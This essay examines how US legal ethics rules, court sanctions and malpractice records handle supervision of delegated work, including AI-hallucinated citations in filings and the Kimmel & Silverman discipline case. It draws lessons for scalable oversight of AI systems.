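# Supervising a more capable subordinate: what legal discipline and malpractice records show, and what follows for overseeing AI

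## What must a lawyer do to supervise delegated work?

In the United States, a lawyer who delegates work is still responsible for it. For example, a partner (an owner of a law firm) might sign a brief that a junior colleague drafted from a student's research and that cites documents an outside company sorted. She is the supervisor because she is responsible for the work, and any person or system that does the work is a subordinate. If the brief is wrong, a judge can fine her, her client can sue her, and the authorities that license lawyers can discipline her.

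Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, which they call scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022), quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), defined it as overseeing systems that may be better than people at "most skills relevant to the task at hand". Law offers useful experience with this problem because lawyers have long been responsible for work they could not fully check, and courts and disciplinary boards record their failures. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) traces the lawyer's signature on court papers to English practice in the time of Sir Thomas More. Lawyers who signed then vouched only for a document's form, and apparently did not vouch for its grounds until the 1800s. Today a federal judge who sanctions a lawyer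 under the signature rule must describe the conduct and explain the reason for the sanction, so even a short order shows something about how the error got through.

### The chain of delegation

Associates, lawyers whom the firm employs but who own no share of it, rank below the partner. Paralegals also work under her and hold no licence to practise. *Watching Over, Watching Out* (Richmond, 2012) describes them investigating facts, researching expert witnesses and preparing responses in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. Some firms employ patent agents, who prepare and file patent applications. Outside vendors include private investigators, appraisers, process servers (who deliver court papers to the people being sued) and companies that handle electronic documents. Co-counsel, lawyers from another firm on the same case, are more often the partner's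 equals than her subordinates. Whether one lawyer supervises another is a question of fact that job titles do not settle.

A lawyer who delegates work to a contractor instead of an employee is still responsible for supervising it. Louisiana's supreme court even applied the rule on assistants in a case where a client had offered to take two settlement cheques to another lawyer for his signature, and the cheques came back with that signature forged. The court treated the client as the assistant.

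### Rules 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3

The American Bar Association, a national organisation of lawyers, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. They become binding only when a state adopts them, and states make their own changes. The rules on supervision were part of the original 1983 set. Fucile writes in *Do You Have a Minute* that the drafters in effect acknowledged that many lawyers worked in firms and that firms had a hierarchy.

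Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who supervise other lawyers. Under paragraph (a), partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that all its lawyers follow the professional rules. Under paragraph (b), anyone who directly supervises another lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that that lawyer follows them. The official comments, which appear with the rule in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Responsibilities of a partner or supervisory lawyer*, give as examples of such measures procedures for detecting conflicts of interest, tracking deadlines, accounting for clients' money and ensuring that inexperienced lawyers are properly supervised. Informal supervision and periodic review are ordinarily enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers, but a large firm may need more, such as a confidential way for junior lawyers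 to take ethical problems to a designated senior partner.

Paragraph (c) is much narrower. It makes a supervisor responsible for another lawyer's violation only if she ordered the conduct, ratified it knowing what it was, or learned of it in time to avoid or limit the damage and failed to take reasonable action. A partner who did not know that her associate was lying to the other side has not violated (c), but the lie may show that she was hardly supervising him, which violates (b).

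Some states have kept only the narrow part of the rule. The Ohio Rules of Professional Conduct's *Rule 5.1* marks paragraphs (a) and (b) as reserved and retains (c). The Texas text in the University of Houston Law Center's *Rule 5.01 Responsibilities of a Partner or Supervisory Lawyer* likewise limits discipline to knowing conduct and treats firm-wide measures as a moral obligation. A partner who is merely careless in supervising her associates does not violate such a rule, so this creates no disciplinary record under it.

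Rule 5.3 repeats the three paragraphs for helpers who are not lawyers. By Richmond's count, every state except California had adopted it in whole or in part by 2012. An assistant's conduct must be "compatible with" the lawyer's obligations. This is a looser standard than the conformity required of subordinate lawyers, because the professional rules do not bind assistants directly. But the lawyer must generally watch assistants more closely, because they usually lack legal training. The rule also covers outside help. The commentary in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) mentions a company that builds a document database for complex litigation and an internet service that stores client files. Under that commentary, the extent of the lawyer's duty depends on the helper's education, experience and reputation, among other things. The American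 Bar Association has since addressed AI tools in Formal Opinion 512.

Under Rule 5.2, a subordinate lawyer must follow the professional rules even when told to do otherwise. But if a question of professional duty is arguable and the supervisor resolves it reasonably, a subordinate who follows that decision commits no violation. The comments to the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Responsibilities of a subordinate lawyer* explain that someone has to decide an arguable question, and that the authority to do so ordinarily lies with the supervisor. *The Silliest Rule of Professional Conduct*, a short essay, argues that the provision applies to so few cases that even a hypothetical example is hard to construct. That may be right, but the rule still shows that the supervisor's authority to decide comes from her position, with no exception for a subordinate who understands the question better than she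 does.

### Reasonable efforts

Rule 1.0, as the Association of Corporate Counsel quotes it, defines reasonable conduct as that of "a reasonably prudent and competent lawyer", but this definition does not specify what a supervisor must do. Court decisions and state bar guidance give some of the specifics. Richmond, drawing on a Louisiana decision, lists giving adequate instructions, monitoring progress, reviewing the completed work and, where necessary, explaining the ethical side of the task.

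The District of Columbia Court of Appeals wrote in 2005 that the rule demands "reasonable efforts," not "overkill", so a supervisor need not duplicate an employee's work or scrutinise it so closely that delegating it no longer saves anything. Bar guidance is more helpful on the minimum. According to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 5.1 Responsibilities of Lawyers Who Have Ownership Interests or are Managers*, emailing everyone the firm's policies is not enough, and managers have to test whether people use them. Supervisors should also review all the written work of the lawyers under them, "at least for a while". Susan Humiston, the director of Minnesota's lawyer-discipline office, argued similarly in the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Your ethical duty of supervision* (2019) that a firm needs training and some form of audit on top of its policies before it can be confident that it has "measures"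 at all.

So a supervisor must review the work but need not redo it. It is harder to determine how much they can catch without redoing it, and the rules leave that question open.

The duty is to make reasonable efforts, so a subordinate's error does not prove a breach. A Colorado lawyer escaped discipline after a process server submitted false information about his deliveries, because the lawyer had instructed and supervised him reasonably. Maryland's highest court found no breach when an assistant failed to pass on a telephone message in time, although the client ended up facing an arrest warrant. Conversely, a lawyer can violate Rule 5.3(a) or (b) even when the assistant has done nothing wrong. Ignorance of an assistant's misconduct is no defence, because a lawyer who was not supervising would be expected not to know about it. Richmond reports that in practice authorities enforce the firm-wide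 duty only when some other violation has occurred. A firm that checks nothing but has no other violation therefore does not appear in the records.

At least one court has rejected the distinction between the subordinate's error and the supervisor's failure. In 2010 Oklahoma's supreme court declared lawyers "fully and absolutely accountable" for the ethical breaches of their employees. The lawyer in that case had hired a man on probation for white-collar crimes and never checked what he was doing, and the man practised law without a licence. Richmond considers the court's reasoning deeply flawed, because it could have disciplined the lawyer for his own total failure to supervise without holding him responsible for the employee's acts. Richmond seems clearly right, since the conditions in Rule 5.3(c) would have no purpose if every breach by an assistant already counted as the lawyer's.

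### Discipline, sanctions and malpractice claims

**Discipline** is a penalty on a lawyer's licence or standing, from a private admonition to disbarment. Almost anyone can prompt a case. The Oklahoma case began when a couple whom the unlicensed man had deceived complained to the state bar. Judges report lawyers too, and a lawyer who knows of a colleague's serious violation may have a duty to report it. Under the Model Rules' wording, the authorities must then show that the supervisor failed to supervise. Negligence is enough, though a knowing failure is more serious. The failure doesn't have to cause serious harm. Delaware's supreme court suspended a managing partner for six months and a day for knowingly failing to supervise his firm's accounting, although no serious harm resulted. Fucile describes prosecutions under Rule 5.1 as rare.

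A court imposes a **sanction** for conduct in a case before it. The best-known source is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal trial courts. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, at least one lawyer must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, unless the party has no lawyer. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, that existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law supports its legal contentions, and that its factual claims and denials have a basis in evidence or otherwise meet the rule's terms. The drafting committee thought it obvious that a lawyer who certifies all this must have read the paper, and it described the signer's responsibility as nondelegable. The Supreme Court had already said in 1989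 that a signature represents that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment".

This duty is stricter than reasonable efforts in one respect, since the signer cannot pass it to a colleague. But the inquiry only has to be reasonable. The committee told judges to avoid hindsight and to consider factors such as how much time the signer had and whether he depended on another lawyer. Whether he violated the duty therefore still depends on what he did and could have known, and relying on someone else can count in his favour.

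Either the opposing party or the judge can start the Rule 11 process. An opponent must first serve the motion and then wait 21 days, during which the lawyer can avoid the motion by withdrawing or correcting the paper. The lawyer gets no grace period when the judge acts on her own. For that reason, Richmond explains, some federal appeals courts require bad faith before a judge may impose sanctions unprompted, while others ask only whether the lawyer's conduct was objectively reasonable. In courts that require bad faith, a careless but honest lawyer may escape a Rule 11 sanction if the judge was the one who noticed the problem. A court that finds a violation must ordinarily hold the law firm jointly responsible. Rule 11 does not cover discovery, which has its own certification rule. Judges can also sanction lawyers under a statute and under the court's inherent powers.

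A **malpractice claim** is a client's demand for compensation for a lawyer's negligence. The client must show negligence and a resulting loss. The negligence can be an employee's, because under vicarious liability an employer must pay for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Negligent supervision is a separate theory, under which the client must prove that the lawyer supervised badly and that this caused the loss. Richmond notes that such a claim against a lawyer needs expert testimony on the standard of care. Clients often plead several theories together, as one did when she lost her case to a time limit after a process server delivered her papers improperly.

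If an employee misses a deadline despite sensible instructions and a working calendar system, the supervisor has probably not committed a disciplinary violation, but the firm may well owe the client money. A payment to a client is therefore weak evidence that supervision was bad. A disciplinary finding under Rule 5.1(b) or 5.3(b) is much better evidence, though it doesn't necessarily show that better supervision would have caught the particular error.

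### Expertise and volume

A subordinate can exceed a supervisor in expertise or in the volume of work they can handle. Suppose a trial lawyer hires an appraiser to value a client's factory. She can read the whole report and still not know whether the figure is right, because she lacks the expertise. Suppose she also hires a company to sort a million emails into those she must give the other side and those she need not. She could judge any one of these emails herself, perhaps better than the company's reviewers, but she will never read them all. More time would help her check the emails, but it would not help much with the valuation unless she spent it learning to value factories.

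Definitions of scalable oversight reflect both difficulties. Bowman and colleagues' definition is about skill. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with using limited human oversight effectively, which is closer to the problem of the emails. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human overseers long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of those companies' new code. A program can also present both difficulties if it is too long for anyone to read and too difficult for the people responsible to follow.

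The Model Rules at least point the lawyer with a million emails usefully towards systems, instructions and periodic review. They fit the case of the appraiser less well. A lawyer must watch an untrained assistant more closely than a fellow lawyer, and may consider a vendor's education and reputation when deciding how much to supervise it, so the duty generally relaxes as the subordinate's competence rises. This is sensible if the competence is real and the supervisor has good grounds for believing in it, but it also means that she may look least closely at the work she is least able to judge.

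## Who finds the errors, and what can the records therefore show?

Records of failed supervision almost always begin after a firm's own checks have failed. If a partner notices that her associate's draft cites a case that does not exist, she removes the citation and nobody outside the firm hears of it. The citation enters the records only if she misses it, someone outside the firm notices it and complains, and a court, licensing authority or insurer documents it. The records therefore contain good evidence of how checks fail but very little of how often they succeed.

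Suppose one firm makes 1,000 errors a year and its reviewers catch 95% of them, so 50 reach outsiders. A second firm makes only 50 errors but checks nothing, so all 50 reach outsiders. If outsiders notice and report half of the errors that reach them, each firm has 25 errors on record for the year, although only the first reviews its work. To tell the firms apart, a researcher would have to know how many errors each one made, and the records don't include that number.

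More errors go unrecorded after they leave the firm. UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) reviewed 520 cases from ten countries in which an official record mentions the suspected or confirmed use of generative AI, and listed ways such use stays out of the record. Court staff or opponents may raise a problem and the parties may resolve it before the hearing. A judge may leave it out of the reasons because it made no difference, or the court may not publish the decision. Sometimes nobody notices the problem. Rule 11's grace period has a similar effect, because a lawyer who uses it leaves no sanctions order to study. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "somewhat chilling" that we see only the cases in which someone got caught and a court reported it.

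What courts publish also affects comparisons between places. The United States accounts for 319 of the UNSW centre's 520 cases. The centre attributes this partly to the size of the American court system and partly to a public service that lets anyone read federal court filings. Many Australian courts, by contrast, publish only selected decisions.

### Complaints and malpractice claims

Most disciplinary complaints come from people who are not lawyers. *Exploring Lawyer Misconduct* (Piquero, Meitl and colleagues, 2016) examined 213 complaints that the Florida Bar resolved in 2001–2002 and found that 90.2% came from outside the legal profession and 9.8% from lawyers, judges and the Bar itself. The study drew about half its sample from complaints that Bar staff had sent on to a grievance committee. Staff had sent on 85% of the sampled complaints from legal professionals. If most complaints go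 no further than the staff, the sample overrepresents those from professionals, and their share of all complaints was below 9.8%.

A client can usually tell that her lawyer missed a hearing or stopped returning her calls, but she is much less likely to recognise that he overlooked the best precedent. Neglect therefore probably makes up a larger share of disciplinary records than of all lawyers' errors, and bad legal reasoning a smaller share.

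Malpractice claims also usually start with a client, but insurers sort them by type of error. The American Bar Association collects their data, and its profile of claims from 2020 to 2023 classed 51% of errors as "substantive", according to Bassingthwaighte's *How to Manage the Risks Associated with Substantive Malpractice Missteps*. Preparing, filing or transmitting documents such as deeds, contracts and wills accounted for over 35% of claims. Bassingthwaighte, a risk manager at a malpractice insurer, regards substantive errors as a competence problem that better office procedures won't easily fix. But the share of errors that a calendar or checklist would not have prevented is probably below 51%, because his list of substantive errors includes failing to find out a deadline and taking on a conflict of interest, and firms have procedures for both.

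LAWPRO, which insures about 33,000 lawyers in Ontario, publishes a different breakdown. Its *Preparedness Above All* attributes 25% of the 3,940 claims reported in 2025 to communication, 23% to inadequate investigation, 19% to time management, 13% to errors of law and 7% to clerical errors. The remainder includes conflicts of interest and fraud. These are counts of allegations, and LAWPRO paid no compensation on about 89% of the claims it closed that year.

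Failed supervision is not among the causes listed, though LAWPRO's *Malpractice Errors by Firm Size* (2006) came closer to counting it. It covered claims from 2000 to 2005 and included a "clerical and delegation" group, which made up between 5.8% and 8.1% of claims, depending on firm size. Most of that group consisted of clerical slips, faulty searches of public records and similar errors. Delegated work that nobody had checked, whether done by an employee or an outsider, accounted for between 1.1% and 2.4% of all claims.

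Even that code covered only missing checks. If a supervisor read a faulty contract and overlooked the fault, the claim presumably went under errors of law or some other heading. Neither LAWPRO's current causes nor the American figures that Bassingthwaighte reports count failed supervision separately, and no other insurer seems to publish such a count. In these statistics, a claim in which an associate misread a statute and a partner approved the result looks the same as one in which a lawyer working alone misread it.

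In 2015, Kritzer and Vidmar wrote in *When the Lawyer Screws Up* that there was "virtually no empirical research on legal malpractice", although medical malpractice has an extensive literature and the United States has about as many lawyers in private practice as doctors treating patients. They pieced together data from American Bar Association reports, individual insurers and regulators in Florida and Missouri, and found two largely separate kinds of claims. Individuals bring mostly small claims over injuries, houses, divorces and debts, and insurers with ties to state bars provide much of the cover. Claims over corporate work are very large, and specialist insurers or groups of insurers cover the firms. The two kinds differ so much that an average across both describes neither well. Corporate work is also more likely to pass through several reviewers, so the claims that would reveal most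 about layered supervision are probably a small part of any total.

### Hallucinated citations

Hallucinated citations are a much easier kind of error to study. These are references, produced by an AI system, to a case or passage that does not exist or does not say what the lawyer claims. Anyone with a legal database can look up the case, so people seldom dispute for long whether the error is real. Judges also often explain in writing how the error got into the brief.

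Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known collection of such cases. It held 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted in October, people representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

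Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers, with a few exceptions, only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He notes that the universe of all fake citations is "necessarily wider". Not every entry led to a penalty, and Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. In early June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw, according to the UNC Law Library, had attached warnings about hallucinated citations to 889 and 797 decisions. The three presumably define a case differently, but their counts still differ widely for errors that courts have already described in public.

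Charlotin's quarterly counts have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth when Robert wrote. He largely credits better AI models and tools. This is plausible, but some of the drop may reflect delay, since older decisions keep turning up. Errors may also have become harder to detect. In February 2026 a federal appeals court, quoted in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Those take longer to find than a case that does not exist. We can't tell from the count alone whether lawyers are filing fewer errors or opponents and judges are noticing fewer of them.

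No one knows how many filings are AI-assisted either, so the rate of these errors is also unknown. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, divides an earlier US total by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio points out that this leaves out every hallucination nobody caught and includes many filings in which nobody used AI. In a survey reported in Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025), nearly 70% of lawyers said they use AI for legal research. Bloomberg Law concluded from this that hallucinations in filings are probably far more common than reported ones.

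Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% in the early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures include errors that a careful lawyer would have removed before filing, which court records omit. But they apply only to those models and requests, and they do not measure how many errors lawyers catch.

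### Why small firms fill the lists

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, took 114 American cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025, and identified the lawyers' firms. Of the 129 firms, counting two government offices, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 had two to 25 lawyers, so 90% were solo or small. Only 11 had more than 25 lawyers. The 90% is a share of firms, not cases, and Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone. Her list also includes large firms such as Butler Snow, the firm in *Johnson v. Dunn*, and Sullivan & Cromwell has since filed hallucinated citations as well.

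We also can't tell from the records whether small firms are more careless, because nobody has counted how many briefs they file or how many they draft with AI. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices. A list of errors from such a profession would contain mostly small firms even if every firm were equally careful.

Lawyers at small firms and in solo practice may still make more errors per brief. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first drew wide attention to hallucinated citations, blamed a research subscription that gave them limited access to federal precedents. A lawyer working alone often has no colleague to read the draft. At a large firm, somebody else may well catch the fake case before filing, and the error then never enters the record. So small firms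 could dominate the list even if lawyers at large firms put just as many hallucinated citations into their first drafts. Large firms' review would deserve credit for that, but a list of the errors that escaped review can't show how much difference review makes.

Disciplinary records also don't capture all lawyers' errors equally. In Illinois, solo practitioners were 19% of practising lawyers in 2001 but 67% of those sanctioned between 1998 and 2002, as Piquero and colleagues note. They cite several explanations from the legal scholar Leslie Levin. Solo lawyers' clients tend to have little money and can complain to the bar for free, whereas corporate clients can negotiate or sue. Solo lawyers also have fewer resources to defend themselves, and the system may be biased against them.

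The Florida data fit this account. The odds that staff would send a complaint forward were 3.7 times as high for solo lawyers as for others, and the odds that the committee would then recommend a sanction were 3.6 times as high. The researchers controlled for sex, experience and whether the complaint came with evidence, but they had no measure of how serious the alleged conduct was, so solo lawyers may have fared worse because their conduct was worse.

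### Who found the fake citations?

No published study seems to record who discovered the error. Pfefferkorn's cases rely on statements by opposing counsel, the court's own investigation or both, and she does not separate them. Vaquill's list of the fields in Charlotin's database includes the AI tool and the penalty but not who found the error. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviews 100 recent American cases involving lawyers, but its published results concern how candid the lawyers were afterwards and what the courts did to them. The best available summary is a news article, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which reports that opposing counsel often point out the fake cases and that judges sometimes find them instead.

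In several named cases, the opposing side raised the errors. In *Mata*, opposing counsel and the court both challenged the citations, and the lawyers responded with purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In *Ayinde*, an English housing case, the local authority's solicitor raised five non-existent cases and threatened to seek costs, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI*. In *Valu*, an Australian immigration case, the government side found the invented citations. In *Flycatcher*, a New York trademark case, opposing counsel reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) concludes from *Flycatcher* that a lawyer might fail to correct errors even after an opponent points them out, so the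 opponent may have to tell the court. If the lawyer in that case had corrected the errors promptly, the court might never have issued an order recording them.

Judges and other decision-makers found the errors in a second group of cases. *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. A Toronto judge found two fictitious cases in *Ko v. Li*. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that a special master, an official whom a court appoints to handle part of a case, was half persuaded by the authorities in a brief, looked them up to learn more, and found that they did not exist. He might have missed the fabrications if the citations had interested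 him less.

Sometimes both sides miss the error. In the Australian prosecution *DPP v GR*, neither side checked defence submissions that contained non-existent cases, and the revised version contained errors too. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes the best example, a California dispute over visits to a dog. A woman's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter to her former partner's lawyer, who did not notice and later cited the same cases in a proposed order. The trial judge adopted the order. The former partner first argued on appeal that the judge had relied on cases that did not exist, and the appeals court held that he had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

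Errors that lawyers find for themselves rarely become public, and usually only because something else went wrong. In *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado disciplinary case that Vaquill summarises, a lawyer discovered fake citations in his filing before a hearing, did not alert the court and falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, with most of the suspension stayed. There might be no public case against him if he had found the fake citations before filing, or perhaps even if he had admitted to them at once. None of the cases above seems to have begun with a client noticing a fake citation, although clients and other lay people start most disciplinary complaints.

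### What opponents look for and what they leave alone

An opposing lawyer is well placed to find errors in a brief because she receives the whole document, has to answer it, usually knows the relevant law, and gains if she can discredit the authorities it cites. A colleague reviewing the brief before filing wants it to be good, but he also wants it finished and may trust its author. Proposals for AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, depend on the same incentive to find an opponent's errors.

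Opposing lawyers also have a financial reason to look for fake citations. Courts increasingly order lawyers who file them to pay for the time their opponents spent on them, and Bloomberg Government reports that in an Illinois case a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fakes. Courts have also denied money to opponents who missed fake citations. In *Noland* the court considered the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side fees, partly because its lawyers seemed to have learned of the fabrications only from the court. A Minneapolis court held in *Nuvola v. Wright* that lawyers' duty to respond to each other's arguments includes "a basic cite-check" of the other side's cases.

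Judges have less time to look for errors. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, complained in 2025 that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had few resources for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations". Practice varies from judge to judge. Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge, told the legal-writing author Garner that before he reads the arguments in any brief, his clerks check whether it quotes its authorities accurately and whether they support the lawyer's claims. His chambers might quickly catch an error that an overloaded trial court would miss.

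Opponents don't reliably catch errors either. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that lawyers used to check an opponent's citations perhaps only when something seemed off. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case in Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker*, lawyers on both sides filed hallucinated cases. Liu and colleagues point out that people representing themselves have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. A fake citation is therefore more likely to be caught, and so to appear in the records, when the opponent is a lawyer with a good database.

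This makes another of Pfefferkorn's findings harder to interpret. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for 56% of her cases and defendants' lawyers for 31%. Plaintiffs' lawyers may use AI more carelessly, or defendants' lawyers may more often have the time and subscriptions to catch their opponents' errors, and her data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Many errors help the opponent, who then has no reason to report them. Suppose an associate overlooks a statute that would have won the case. The other side's lawyer may well notice, but pointing it out would hurt his own client. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a range of AI's legal mistakes, with fake cases at one end and "arguments that quietly hurt the client" at the other. Sanctions orders are a poor place to look for these quieter errors, because a sanction requires a false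 or baseless filing and a weak argument is usually neither.

Work outside court often has no opponent. An error in a will can go unnoticed until the client dies, and a defective contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute. Estates, trusts and probate produced 13.58% of the claims in the American Bar Association's 2020–2023 data, more than any other field, so malpractice claims capture some of the errors that sanctions orders miss. But someone must first notice the error, suffer a loss and think it worth suing over. When a lawyer omits an argument, the person best placed to complain is usually the client, who hired a lawyer because she couldn't judge such things herself.

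## What were disciplined supervisors not doing, and does requiring firm-wide systems help?

Disciplinary decisions about supervision mostly concern lawyers who hardly checked their subordinates' work. The decisions often describe in detail what the supervisor was looking at while things went wrong.

### One lawyer in a branch office

The Supreme Court of Maryland's *Attorney Grievance Commission v. Kimmel* (2008) concerns Kimmel & Silverman, a Pennsylvania firm that sued car manufacturers for buyers of defective cars. Manufacturers that lost might have to pay the buyer's legal fees, so they had a strong reason to settle. The firm's founders, Craig Kimmel and Robert Silverman, estimated that about 99% of their cases settled if handled properly. This high settlement rate let the firm take on so many cases that some of its senior lawyers had 1,000 or more each.

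In 2004 the firm decided to expand into Maryland, where neither founder had a law licence. It could not find a suitable local specialist, so it hired Robin Katz on the day of her only interview. She had been a lawyer since 1996 but had mainly handled disability benefits claims, where nobody argued the other side. Her references described her as organised and able to carry a large caseload. Robert Rapkin, the lawyer who interviewed her, knew that she had never tried a case before a jury, but he did not find out that she had never handled a contested case. Nobody at the firm, including Katz, had ever filed a case in Maryland's main trial courts.

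After a month's training in Pennsylvania, Katz opened the Maryland office and worked there alone for all but two weeks. She opened the post, sorted the phone messages and did the photocopying. She also had to report how many sheets of paper she used each month.

The partners watched her output closely. She had to file ten lawsuits a week from September and fifteen a week from January 2005. She also had to settle enough cases to bring in $10,000 a week in fees. When she fell short in November, Rapkin sent her an email, copied to both partners, that said in part "no excuses, don't call, no need to talk". In about a year she filed 461 lawsuits and took responsibility for more than 500 matters. She asked several times for a paralegal in her office, and in December the office manager replied to one of these requests by reminding her to file fifteen lawsuits a week.

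Kimmel began supervising Katz in January 2005. In May he offered to help her "break the backlog" by having her write at least ten detailed letters a day to opposing lawyers, three days a week, with copies to him. He told her he spent 30 to 60 minutes a month catching up on each of his own files. The court calculated that doing the same for the cases in her letters would take Katz 15 to 30 hours a week.

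Nobody watched her deadlines in the same way. The firm's computerised calendar sent reminders to the responsible lawyer and let supervisors see whether she was meeting her deadlines. But it only covered deadlines that someone had entered, and Katz did not enter them in 47 cases against Nissan and Toyota. The manufacturers' lawyers demanded evidence from her clients, and when she failed to supply it, they asked the courts to dismiss the cases. Judges gave her extra time in 28 of the cases. She filed nothing in 18 of those and filed late in the other ten. The courts eventually dismissed all 47 cases with prejudice, so the clients could not bring them again.

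The Pennsylvania office learned of one dismissal at the end of June 2005. Silverman asked Katz about it and concluded that it was an isolated mistake. In July the office manager asked Katz about court orders in other cases. Katz played them down, and neither partner followed up. Meanwhile, Katz was sending Kimmel copies of letters supposedly written in at least ten cases that she knew the courts had already dismissed. She resigned in August. Silverman drove to the Maryland office for the first time that day and found an associate who looked, he said, "like a beaten dog", and stacks of unfiled papers.

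The partners argued that no reasonable supervision could have prevented this, and that other lawyers at the firm managed larger caseloads with the same procedures. The court answered that supervision has to suit the particular lawyer, and that the partners had no grounds to assume Katz was competent in a field new to her. It also criticised them for reviewing her performance from files she had chosen herself and carried to Pennsylvania, which it compared to an artist showing a portfolio. Because she could defeat the deadline system by ignoring it, the partners needed another way to check whether she was using it.

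Visiting the office would not necessarily have been enough. Rapkin went there three or four times, mostly to interview candidates for the paralegal job, and noticed nothing unusual. Having somebody other than Katz see the incoming post would probably have been more useful. In the autumn of 2004 some of it did go to Pennsylvania, because the firm had put its Pennsylvania address on its Maryland court papers. This left Katz too little time to respond, so the firm corrected the address, and many documents then went straight to Katz, who could hide them. The court did not comment on this change. A clerk in Pennsylvania who logged each document before forwarding it could have exposed the problem without knowing any Maryland law.

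Kimmel considered client complaints the more typical sign of an overloaded lawyer, and he pointed out that he had received none. Even after the 47 dismissals, only one of the firm's Maryland clients complained to the disciplinary authority.

The court suspended both partners indefinitely and allowed them to apply for reinstatement after 90 days. Neither was licensed in Maryland, but the suspension barred them from supervising lawyers there. Katz had already consented to disbarment. The majority gave the partners credit for an "intense, immediate, and largely effective" recovery, in which they hired three Maryland lawyers, reassigned Katz's cases within two to four weeks and offered settlements to clients who made claims. Judge Battaglia, joined by Judge Eldridge, agreed that the partners had broken the rules and should be suspended indefinitely, but thought 90 days far too short. She pointed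 out that one client, Charles Carter, had written to the Pennsylvania office repeatedly for more than five months before anyone replied. The dissent seems right that the recovery was not immediate. The quick hiring also counts somewhat against the partners, because it suggests that they could have sent help when Katz first asked.

### Policies without checks

Kristen Naros, a Minnesota lawyer practising alone, had a policy of signing every document her office filed in court. Her paralegal apparently worked properly for six years. Then, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2020), the paralegal began forging Naros's signature, writing to courts and clients in her name, and using filing procedures that kept her from finding out. The Minnesota State Bar Association adds that the paralegal falsely notarised statements about the delivery of court papers in several cases. Naros admitted that her policy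 gave her no way to tell when someone else had signed. The policy also did not require a copy of each signed document in the client's file. The Minnesota Supreme Court publicly reprimanded her for failing to supervise the paralegal and for neglecting a client's cases (*In re Disciplinary Action Against Naros*, 2019).

Naros's policy set out what her staff should do but did not help her find out whether they did it. Kimmel & Silverman's calendar had a similar weakness, as did the written AI policies that lawyers at some firms later ignored.

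*When in Charge* (O'Roark, 2007), an article by a consultant to a Kentucky malpractice insurer, describes a firm that had no such system. In 1993 an insurance company sent a claim to the firm's senior partner, who passed it to a colleague. The client didn't know this and kept asking the partner for news, but got no reply. The colleague had no contact with the client for nearly two years, then handed the case to a junior lawyer. A court had dismissed the claim because the firm missed the time limit, and the junior lawyer revived part of it. After the junior lawyer left in 1998, the colleague took the case back and kept ignoring the client, who fired the firm a year later.

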